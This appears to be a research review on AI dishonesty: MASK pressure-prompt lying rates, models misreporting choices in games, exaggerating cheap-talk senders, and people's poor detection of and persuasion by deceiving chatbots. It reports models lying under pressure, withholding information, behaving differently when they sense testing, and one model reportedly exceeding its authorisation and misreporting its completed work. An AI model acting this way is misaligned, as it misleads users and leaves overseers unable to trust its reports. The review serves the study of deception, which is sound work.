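To tell whether people trust an AI system too much or too little, we need to know how often it says false things, and why. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it gives everyone that answer, it has made an error. If it normally answers Canberra but agreed with a user who had just said Sydney, it showed sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's view even when it is mistaken. A chatbot comes closest to lying when it contradicts its usual answer because its instructions give it a reason to, as it might if a travel company that flies only to Sydney used it to answer customers.

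Sycophancy isn't always dishonest, because a user's opinion is some evidence about the facts. An unsure model may reasonably move towards the user's view, as a person would. To show dishonesty, a researcher would need evidence that the user's remark changed the model's answer but not its estimate of what is true.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separately tests how often a model gets facts wrong, whether it invents the contents of files, whether it corrects users' false premises, and whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, according to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026).

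### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Anthropic uses the MASK benchmark to test whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Researchers ask the model three neutral questions to find out what it believes, and for yes-or-no facts they check that belief with two related questions. They also give the model a "pressure prompt", which gives it a reason to say something false. A second language model works out what each answer claims. The researchers then compare the model's belief with what it said under pressure to score honesty, and with the truth to score accuracy.

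Some pressure prompts ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, invent statistics or defend a false statement it has already made. Others include private facts in the model's instructions and encourage it to tell the user something different. For this second kind, the researchers skip the neutral questions and assume that the model believes those facts.

Ten well-known models in the 2025 paper lied in 27% to 63% of the examples, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lying least often and Grok 2 most often. The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring 86% of the time.

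Newer scores on a public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, range from 42 to 96 out of 100. The top score, 96.3, is barely above the 96.1 that led an earlier copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK*, in September 2025. Many of the models listed date from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic reported 92% for a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026, but nobody had independently verified the figure at the time.

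The score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so it counts evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief along with honest answers. A model that scores 96 was therefore honest less than 96% of the time. Evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief make up about 25 to 35% of responses. If the figure is 30% for a model that scores 60, the model lied in 40% of examples and was honest in 30%. It therefore lied in 57% of the examples where it had a belief and took a clear position. For a model that scores 96, the same calculation gives 6%.

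Larger models may not inevitably lie more. Ren and colleagues are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale, because other versions of their measure gave weaker negative correlations. A blogger who ran MASK on seven newer models reports in *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* that most fitted the earlier pattern of larger models lying more, but two were much more honest than expected for their size. The blogger doesn't name the two models or give figures. If the result holds up, it suggests that developers can train a highly capable model to resist this kind of pressure to lie.

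MASK counts only false statements, so a model can score well on it and still mislead by leaving things out. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model a search tool whose results the user couldn't see, then planted fake results. The model sometimes withheld information about Anthropic from the user.

### Deception that nobody asked for

Some MASK prompts explicitly ask for a falsehood, so a model that complies may be following instructions. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested whether models mislead when nobody mentions deception. They had 18 models play two-player games in which each player chooses A or B.

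In the main game, Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. A model that wanted a match and had picked A could gain by claiming to have picked B. The researchers counted how often the message contradicted the choice, then changed one feature of the game at a time. Each model played each version 144 times.

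| Change to the game | Models that misreported reliably less often |
|---|---|
| Nobody can win any points | 11 of 18 |
| The other player chooses before seeing the message | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 of 18 |
| Both players do best by cooperating | 4 of 18 |

All 18 models misreported their choice in at least one version, and the highest misreporting rate in Matching Pennies was about 50%. At that rate, the other player learns nothing from the message. A model that misreported every time would do worse against a clever opponent, who could assume the opposite of what it said.

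Many models thus misled more when it could help them win, but the cooperative game fits this pattern less well. Taylor and Bergen count four models in their results for that game but only one in their discussion. Models contradicted themselves in about 12% of cooperative games, usually by announcing the cooperative choice and then picking the safe one. That could be a way to guard against a partner who doesn't cooperate.

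Models trained to reason before answering misreported more in Matching Pennies than similar models without that training. But on the MASK leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82 with reasoning and 72 without it. Reasoning may help a model spot when deception would benefit it, but these results don't show that it makes models less honest in general.

The games also had no human receivers, so they measure how often models send misleading messages, not how often people believe them. Wording also affected the results, as one model misreported significantly less often when Taylor and Bergen told it more about what the other player knew.

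### AI senders in the cheap-talk game

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put models in the position of a manager who wants a bigger budget than the project needs. The model saw a number, θ, between 0 and 1, and its goal was to get the receiver to choose an action higher than θ by a known bias, b. In theory, the model should name only the broad category that θ falls into.

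The planned experiment had four models, five levels of bias, three versions of the prompt and 200 values of θ, which makes 12,000 messages. The researchers later added four newer reasoning models and other prompts, for a total of 39,569 messages. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about θ the messages removed, using the three original prompts and leaving out one model that often ignored the required format:

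| Bias (b) | Most that theory allows | AI senders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% |

The models revealed far more than the theory allows because they typically reported the value they saw plus their bias (θ + b). With a bias of 0.12, a model that saw 0.50 would tend to report 0.62. Human senders also tend to give an exact figure and exaggerate it, but this experiment had no human group for comparison.

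Whether such a message deceives anyone depends on the receiver. Someone who takes 0.62 at face value does exactly what the sender wants, but subtracting 0.12 gives the true value. The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' messages, so it corrected for the bias automatically, which a person who didn't know the bias couldn't do.

Being vague would not have helped the models against this receiver. With a bias (b) of 0.12, a sender has an average loss of b², or 0.014, if the receiver corrects for its exaggeration. Using the two categories that theory predicts would raise the loss to about 0.050, because the receiver would know less about θ. When the prompt included the number of categories to expect, the reasoning models named a correct category in 20 to 99% of messages, and the others almost never did. Capable models could therefore produce the theoretical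 strategy when given a hint, but didn't use it without one. The experiment can't show whether they would be vague when vagueness would reduce their loss.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

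*The Wall Street Journal*, reporting on the tests, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had or hadn't done. Neither report gives rates or explains how the testers distinguished deception from mistakes. A model can wrongly report that it finished a task because it lost track of its work.

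The newer model had, however, become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 makes up facts and flatters users markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says this model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

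A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found this model more likely than other recent ones to say it was being tested. Anthropic also tried the model out internally and in simulations it thought the model couldn't distinguish from real use, and the results looked good. That is some reassurance, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement of what the model could distinguish.

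### How an AI speaker differs from a human one

In die-roll experiments, people give up money to be honest and to look honest. None of the tests above shows that AI models have a similar aversion to lying, but they show that instructions can make models more or less honest. Telling models to "always be honest" improved their honesty on MASK by about 12%, according to Ren and colleagues, but asking for honesty in the cheap-talk game made almost no difference.

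The business that runs a chatbot often writes its instructions, which users usually can't see, so it seems sensible to ask what that business wants, as one would with a salesperson's employer. This is an inference from how chatbots work and from the tests with private instructions, not something these studies measured in real businesses.

Designers can also penalize an AI speaker for lying. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), AI senders described job candidates, insurance claims and used cars to AI receivers, who could pay to check some of what they were told. Senders lost points if a reliable check exposed a false statement. As the options for checking changed, the senders shifted between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving things out. A listener who can check only some statements should therefore not assume that the others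 are equally reliable.

Reputation also works differently for chatbots. A colleague who lies to you may lose your help for years, whereas a chatbot that misleads you may start its next conversation with no record of it, and has no career to protect. Its developer does have a reputation, and may retrain or withhold a model that deceives people, as OpenAI did. But a developer can respond only to deception it discovers, so its reputation probably protects users less against a single misleading answer that nobody reports.

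It is less clear whether a model's style changes when it is dishonest. In the games Taylor and Bergen studied, reasoning models wrote longer preliminary reasoning before sending a misleading message. A user who sees only the message can't use that clue, and the researchers didn't test whether the messages themselves looked different. In the JANUS experiment, giving a model a goal changed the order and wording of its summaries, but a reader with only one summary has no neutral version to compare it with. Text chat also lacks cues such as a nervous voice or shifting gaze, though these are poor guides to human honesty.

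Many people use copies of the same model, so users should be able to learn something from its record with others. In this respect it is more predictable than a human stranger. But its record may not carry over to other instructions, subjects or incentives. In Matching Pennies, many models became more honest merely because the other player had already chosen. A new version can also behave differently under almost the same name, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did. None of these studies followed one model across many users, so how well its record carries over in ordinary use is unknown.

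### Why there is no single base rate

A base rate of lies for AI systems would have to combine the lie rate in each kind of conversation with how common that kind is:

Base rate = (share of conversations of kind 1 × lie rate in kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × lie rate in kind 2) + …

MASK estimates how often a model lies under pressure, but not how often that pressure arises. Suppose a model lies in 40% of conversations that put it under pressure and never otherwise. It would lie in 0.4% of all conversations if one in 100 involved such pressure, and in 8% if one in five did. MASK's prompts are also unusually difficult, because their writers were trying to get seven existing models to lie.

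The answer also depends on what counts as a lie. In the cheap-talk game, models with a bias usually reported false numbers, so a strict count would put their lie rate close to 100%. Yet a receiver who knew the bias could recover nearly all of the truth. MASK doesn't count omissions, which could matter more to someone asking a chatbot for financial advice. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes how the Center for AI Safety, which helped create MASK, rates models on several tests. One of them, Machiavelli, measures strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and a model's rate there may differ from its rate on MASK.

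## Can people tell when an AI system is deceiving them?

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a chatbot's deception, using a detective game at an Italian science festival. Benchmarks such as MASK can't test this because they have no human listener. Each player questioned two chatbots, knowing that exactly one was free to deceive, and then chose which one to shut off. Players picked the deceiver in 235 of 415 games (56.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

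### Picking the deceiver out of two chatbots

In one of the game's three stories, someone has sent an insulting email from a festival's account, and the suspects are two chatbots that handle its messages. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told one chatbot that it had sent the email on purpose and could lie if that helped it survive. They told the other that it had been busy with routine checks and must always tell the truth. Each had to persuade the player not to shut it off. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions, and neither chatbot saw the other's answers.

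The deceiver could tell the truth whenever that seemed more convincing, so no single question was sure to expose it. This made the game harder than the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, which you can solve by asking either guard what the other would say.

Choosing between two suspects is easier than judging one alone, because the player can compare them. A standard conversion allows for this:

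d′ = √2 × z(share correct) = √2 × 0.167 ≈ 0.24

People show the same sensitivity, on average, when they judge whether other people are lying. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since RogueAI players could ask questions and most participants in lie-detection experiments only watch recordings. But the result gives no reason to think that people are much better or worse at detecting deception by a chatbot than by a person.

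Candussio and colleagues read the transcripts to see what players had tried:

| What players did | Share of games | Correct when they did it | Correct when they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused a chatbot directly | 37% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asked about a specific fact in the story | 43% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Asked a hypothetical question, as in the riddle | 7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

The most common strategy was to ask both chatbots nearly the same questions, which players did in 65% of games. Winners did this only slightly more often than losers, and the difference could easily be chance. Asking more questions didn't help either, as players who asked all eight were right 56.4% of the time.

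Direct accusations have the clearest link with success, a negative one, but even this gap narrowly misses statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06, calculated from the published percentages). Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who accused a chatbot had already made up their minds, and that the accusation gave it a chance to make a convincing denial. Players may also have resorted to accusations when they were stuck, in which case the accusations themselves did no harm.

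Asking about facts didn't help, which is less surprising because both chatbots had equally good information about the case, and players had no logs or witnesses to check the answers against.

### Why a simple classifier did better

The deceiver's answers were a little shorter than the truthful chatbot's (71 words on average, against 75), and more of them contained a hedge such as "perhaps" or "probably" (30%, against 17%). The deceiver also asked the player questions three times as often. Candussio and colleagues put these measures, along with the use of ellipses, into a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns measurements into a probability. The formula identified the deceiver in 75.6% of games, 19 percentage points more than the players did.

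The comparison is unfair to the players. The researchers fitted the formula to about 330 games in which they had marked the deceiver, then tested it on the rest. Players found out who the deceiver was only after giving their verdict, and nobody had told them to look at style. Candussio and colleagues also tried picking the chatbot that wrote fewer words, a rule that needs no training. It was right 60.8% of the time, only four percentage points better than the players, and the researchers chose it after seeing that the deceiver wrote less. Players had no way to know whether to suspect shorter or longer answers.

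The clues may also have come from the researchers' instructions more than from deception. In all three stories, the researchers instructed the deceptive chatbot to divert the conversation if the player asked about a particular point, such as how it had sent the email. Asking a question back is an obvious way to do that. The truthful chatbot had to explain anything it left out, which takes more words. The formula may therefore detect chatbots that are following an instruction to dodge questions, and might fail with one that lies fluently.

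Nobody has tested the formula on another model. The players were festival visitors of various ages with no money at stake, and their experience with chatbots is unknown. The game shows that the answers contained useful clues and that players made little use of them, but not how well people would do compared with the formula if both had the same preparation.

### Rejecting a false claim

Detecting a deceiver is different from rejecting a false claim. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will reject "Sydney" whether the chatbot is lying or mistaken. Conversely, a RogueAI player could correctly pick the deceiver without working out what had happened. Resisting persuasion, or keeping your belief when someone argues against it, is a third ability. It is useful only if the argument is misleading, since a person whom nobody can persuade will also keep their mistaken beliefs.

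Several experiments have tested the second and third abilities without asking participants to look for a deceiver. Because the researchers made an AI system argue for falsehoods in each experiment, the results measure only how often deception works once it happens. The chance that a chatbot deceives someone also depends on how often it tries, and is the product of the two rates. If a chatbot argued for a wrong answer in one conversation out of 100, and this changed the person's answer from right to wrong in 15% of those conversations, it would mislead 15 people in 10,000.

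In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, people saw an AI system's verdict on the headline and could change their answer. According to the study's preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), about half of the verdicts were wrong, and 289 people saw only a label, "true" or "false", while the other 300 also saw a reason.

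The researchers prepared the reasons in advance with GPT-3, a much weaker model than those now in use. They had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for every headline, then selected and checked the results. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour.

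Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the preprint reports that a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points and a false explanation lowered it by a further 0.72, but these figures come from a regression in which several effects overlap, so they may not be the full changes in people's ratings.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed people's ratings more (by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones). A simpler explanation is that deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings, if people's first ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale. Someone who rightly gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The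 researchers also hadn't planned this comparison before the experiment, which is another reason for caution.

People were less convinced by explanations that wouldn't support the verdict even if true. Such explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than logically valid ones did. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the study, cites this as a reason to teach logical thinking. Such teaching may help, but the study didn't test it, and people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably harder to mislead. People who said they knew a lot about a false headline's topic believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

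(The preprint also reports a test with trivia, and one of its printed examples is the wrong way round. It counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and treats as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders really are orange. The headline results don't depend on this item, but the error suggests that some others may have slipped through.)

These participants lost nothing by believing a false headline. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), by contrast, people earned money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with another person and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human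 partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz taker. The researchers told Claude that the quiz was a role-play, that it could lie and that it must never reveal which side it was on.

Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI system and might not be helpful, so they had some reason to be careful.

| | Claude | Paid human | No partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the partner towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
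| Followed the partner towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

(The first and third rows probably differ because some questions asked for forecasts. For those, the "right" answer was the partner's best guess, which could turn out to be wrong.)

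People rejected Claude's wrong answers slightly more than half the time. They would have got about 30% of the questions wrong without a partner, so Claude's arguments led to about 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions, roughly twice the increase caused by the paid humans' arguments. In a follow-up experiment, wrong advice from DeepSeek v3 reduced the share of correct answers from 75.3% to 57.8%. DeepSeek also misled people more often than the human partners had on the same types of question, but this comparison is weaker because those humans took part in the first experiment.

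Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the human partners, and used more words that express total certainty, such as "definitely". People were more likely to follow partners who used such words, which may explain part of Claude's success. Hedging helped to identify the deceiver in RogueAI, but Claude hedged less than the human partners, so a quiz taker who treated hedging as a sign of deception would have trusted Claude more than a person.

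### Resisting persuasion

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories, a harder subject than quiz questions, which have settled answers and which few people care about deeply. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers included only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75. Each person then exchanged up to ten messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory.

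The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points on average when the model argued for it, and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. One person went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour.

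The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place. The safeguards made little difference. The model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and raised belief in them by 11.9 points.

Participants showed no sign of noticing anything wrong. They rated the AI system as about equally unbiased whichever side it took. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), and their trust in AI rose more (0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). They also found the chatbot less adversarial when it promoted the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot promoting the theory was agreeing with them rather than challenging them. Nobody asked participants whether the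 chatbot was lying, so the experiment can't show how many would have said yes.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

A speaker has a truth advantage to the extent that they persuade more people when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. There are good reasons to expect one. True claims usually have more evidence behind them, and people are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones than is commonly thought. But a speaker who is willing to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

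The table shows how far each persuader moved people in each direction. For the quiz, the figures are percentage points of correct answers gained or lost compared with having no partner. For conspiracy theories, they are points of belief, counting disbelief as the truth:

| Persuader | Towards the truth | Towards the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Paid humans, quiz | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 12.2 | 15.1 |
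| DeepSeek v3, quiz | 8.3 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o without safeguards, conspiracy theories | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, conspiracy theories | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments, conspiracy theories | 11.2 | 4.8 |

Only the last row shows a clear truth advantage, but the quiz figures are misleading. People who worked alone in the first experiment already got 70.2% right, so honest advice could add at most 29.8 points, while deceptive advice could remove up to 70.2. Claude's honest advice produced 41% of the possible gain, and its deceptive advice produced 22% of the possible loss. For the paid humans, the figures were 26% and 11%. By this measure, the truth did have an advantage in the quiz, since correcting people who would have been wrong was easier than misleading people who would have been right. Claude's deceptive arguments still changed more answers in total than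 its honest ones, because more people would have been right without advice.

The conspiracy experiments largely avoid this problem because people started near the middle of the scale and had about as much room to move up as down. When GPT-4o was free to lie, Costello and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two directions. Very large changes, however, were more often towards disbelief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

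In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This made little difference to how well it argued against conspiracy theories, but more than halved its effect when it argued for them. This was partly because the model didn't really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was meant to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, and in a sample of them the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present the facts. The model was also less persuasive when it did promote a theory. When the researchers compared only theories that it would argue both for and against, the gap between its effects in the two directions shrank from about 6 points to 3.2 (p = 0.038).

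About half of this truth advantage therefore came from the model abandoning its task. The other half doesn't necessarily mean that listeners judged arguments any better, because the model now had fewer convincing falsehoods to use. A chatbot that ignores the instruction, or never receives it, would not protect its users in the same way.

The chatbot could still mislead people with accurate claims. Costello and colleagues had another AI system score each of its claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. With the new instruction, claims in favour of conspiracy theories averaged 90 and claims against them averaged 91, yet belief in the theories rose by 4.8 points. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and checking each claim separately would have exposed little of it. In the first experiment, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 13.4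 points.

### After people have been misled

To try to reverse the effect, Costello and colleagues told everyone who had heard a chatbot's arguments for a conspiracy theory that it might have misled them. These participants then talked to a second chatbot, which could read the first conversation and had instructions to correct each false claim. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, and ended up slightly lower than before the first conversation.

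This result is encouraging, but the conditions were ideal. The correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what the person had heard, and the researchers had said that the first chatbot was unreliable. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they thought they were supposed to. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out. Danry and colleagues also told participants at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive, but they don't report whether this changed anyone's beliefs about the headlines.

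People can also become suspicious without being told. Liu and colleagues found that people followed Claude's wrong advice less as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but followed its right advice almost as often as before. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer while they stayed at least 80% confident of the right one, quiz takers followed it on 60.5% of questions, down from 72.6%. When the same thing happened with a human partner, the figure hardly changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

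Liu and colleagues found this pattern while exploring the data, so it is tentative. It suggests that people judge an AI system by its responses to questions they can already answer, then carry that judgment over to questions they can't. Someone who asks a chatbot only about unfamiliar subjects could not test it this way.

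## Do people learn from experience how reliable an AI system is?

People soon rely less on a chatbot that keeps misleading them if they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues found that without that feedback, students followed a chatbot that had been wrong all four times about as often as one that had been right every time. Most of the research in the previous section tested persuasion in a single conversation, but these four experiments had people deal with the same advisor repeatedly.

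### Giving a chatbot a good or bad record

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The researchers picked questions that people tend to get wrong. For example, students had to say which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates (forwards), and when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10 (day 9, not day 5). The students got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

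Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. The students knew only that it might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the advisor its track record. A helpful advisor always defended the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. For these conversations, the researchers used two questions that the student had got right and two that the student had got wrong, choosing the ones the student felt surest about:

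| Student's first answer | Helpful advisor | Unhelpful advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Right (two questions) | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Wrong (two questions) | Disagrees | Agrees |

Each advisor agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so the student could not tell them apart by counting agreements.

The fifth conversation tested how much the record mattered. The advisor always argued against the student's answer, and succeeded if the student switched. Unsure students might switch anyway, so the researchers compared the success rate with a chance rate that depends on the student's confidence, c:

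Chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

By this formula, a student who was 20% confident would switch 40% of the time by chance, and a student who was 95% confident would switch 2.5% of the time.

### What feedback changed

In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never learned the answers. In both, the fifth question was one the student felt very unsure about, and the advisor was correct about half the time.

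The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one that the student was most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, so the advisor was always wrong. Some students had conversations, as before, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many students switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question:

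| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | about 40% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | about 40% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% | about 3% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% | about 3% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% | about 3% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% | about 3% |

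With feedback, the LLM lost much of its influence if it had a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no reliable difference. The unhelpful LLM's apparent lead in the third experiment (48% against 38%) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

Even with feedback, students who were unsure of their answer often followed an advisor they had just seen fail four times. In the first experiment, 61% did, well above chance. In the third experiment, where students felt sure of their answers, 21% followed the unhelpful LLM, a rate not reliably above chance (p = 0.067).

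Learning from a good record can also lead people to accept wrong advice. The 67% in the third experiment are students who gave up a correct answer to follow an advisor that had always been right before but was now wrong. Relying on such an advisor is sensible, but it can mislead people if the advisor becomes less reliable.

Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, but on the researchers' main measure a good record helped both by a similar amount. Students may therefore have learned that the advisor's answers tended to be right without developing any rapport with it. A secondary measure, the change in students' confidence, suggested that a good record helped more in conversation, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

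### Why people did better with human advisors

In Pescetelli and Yeung's dot-counting task, the advisors spoke in recorded human voices. People followed the more accurate advisors more, even without feedback. They also gave more weight to advisors who were always right when they said "I'm sure".

One reason for the difference is that better advisors agreed with participants more often in the dot task, whereas Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue.

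The students' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so when a chatbot contradicted an answer they felt sure of, they had little way of knowing which was mistaken. The results show that students couldn't judge the LLM's reliability from its arguments alone, but people may still learn from a chatbot's answers on subjects they know well. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, where people knew more of the answers, they came to follow Claude somewhat less.

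The amount of practice may also matter. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants heard each advisor 100 times, while the students had only four conversations before the test. A person who uses a chatbot for months might notice weaker clues.

Jones and colleagues also suggest that conversation can hide an advisor's ignorance. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, advisors estimated the dates of historical events, and an advisor who dated the US Constitution to 1450 would obviously know little about it. An LLM can make an equally bad answer sound reasonable by explaining it.

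Outside the laboratory, people may wait years to find out whether a chatbot's financial or career advice was good, and even then the outcome depends on many things besides the advice.

### LLMs gained more from a good record than people did

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with human advisors. The researchers recruited American adults online (average age 37) and had some of them act as advisors. Like GPT-5, the human advisors had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Everyone who received advice also got feedback, and their advisor had either a helpful or a mixed record.

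| Share of participants who ended with the advisor's answer | GPT-5 | Another participant |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 83% | 65% |
| First conversation, if they disagreed | 83% | 50% |
| Fifth conversation, helpful record | 90% | 51% |
| Fifth conversation, mixed record | 55% | 45% |

(The first row includes conversations in which the advisor defended the answer that the participant already had.)

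Only the LLM clearly benefited from having been right. Feedback showing a mixed record, with two mistakes, removed most of the LLM's advantage over human advisors. The remaining 10-point lead could be due to chance, given groups of 77 and 53 people.

A good record may have helped the LLM more than the human advisors because people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so treat its record as a better guide to its next answer. Another explanation is that the human advisors often couldn't explain the right answer. When defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One advisor supported a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant who learned that such an advisor had been right might reasonably attribute that to luck. An expert human advisor might have gained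 as much from a good record as the LLM did.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI system. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% guessed that their advisor was an AI, but so did 53% of those who talked to a person. The comparison therefore shows the effect of what the advisors wrote, and can't isolate the effect of believing that an advisor is an AI.

(Nearly half of the people who talked to GPT-5 did so because no human partner was available within three minutes, so the two groups were not fully random. The main results held when the researchers left these people out.)

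### Does reliance only fall?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on LLMs starts high, and that bad experience lowers it more than good experience raises it. GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any track record. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a reliable increase. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, students relied on the LLM about as much at the end as at the beginning.

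Reliance does seem to start high, but the evidence that it can't grow is weaker. The advisor defended the right answer in 80% of the first conversations used for comparison, but in only about half of the fifth conversations. When the researchers used only first conversations in which the advisor was equally likely to defend either answer, a helpful record raised GPT-5's success from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). In a different version of this analysis, the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.098).

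Reliance had more room to rise in the third experiment. The helpful LLM persuaded 67% of students who had feedback and 38% of those who didn't, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance given the size of the groups. Students in the first group had twice learned from feedback that the LLM was right when they had felt sure it was wrong. They seem to have trusted it more as a result, so seeing that an LLM has been right before can matter when people have reason to doubt its advice.

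### Rejecting a false claim but still trusting its source

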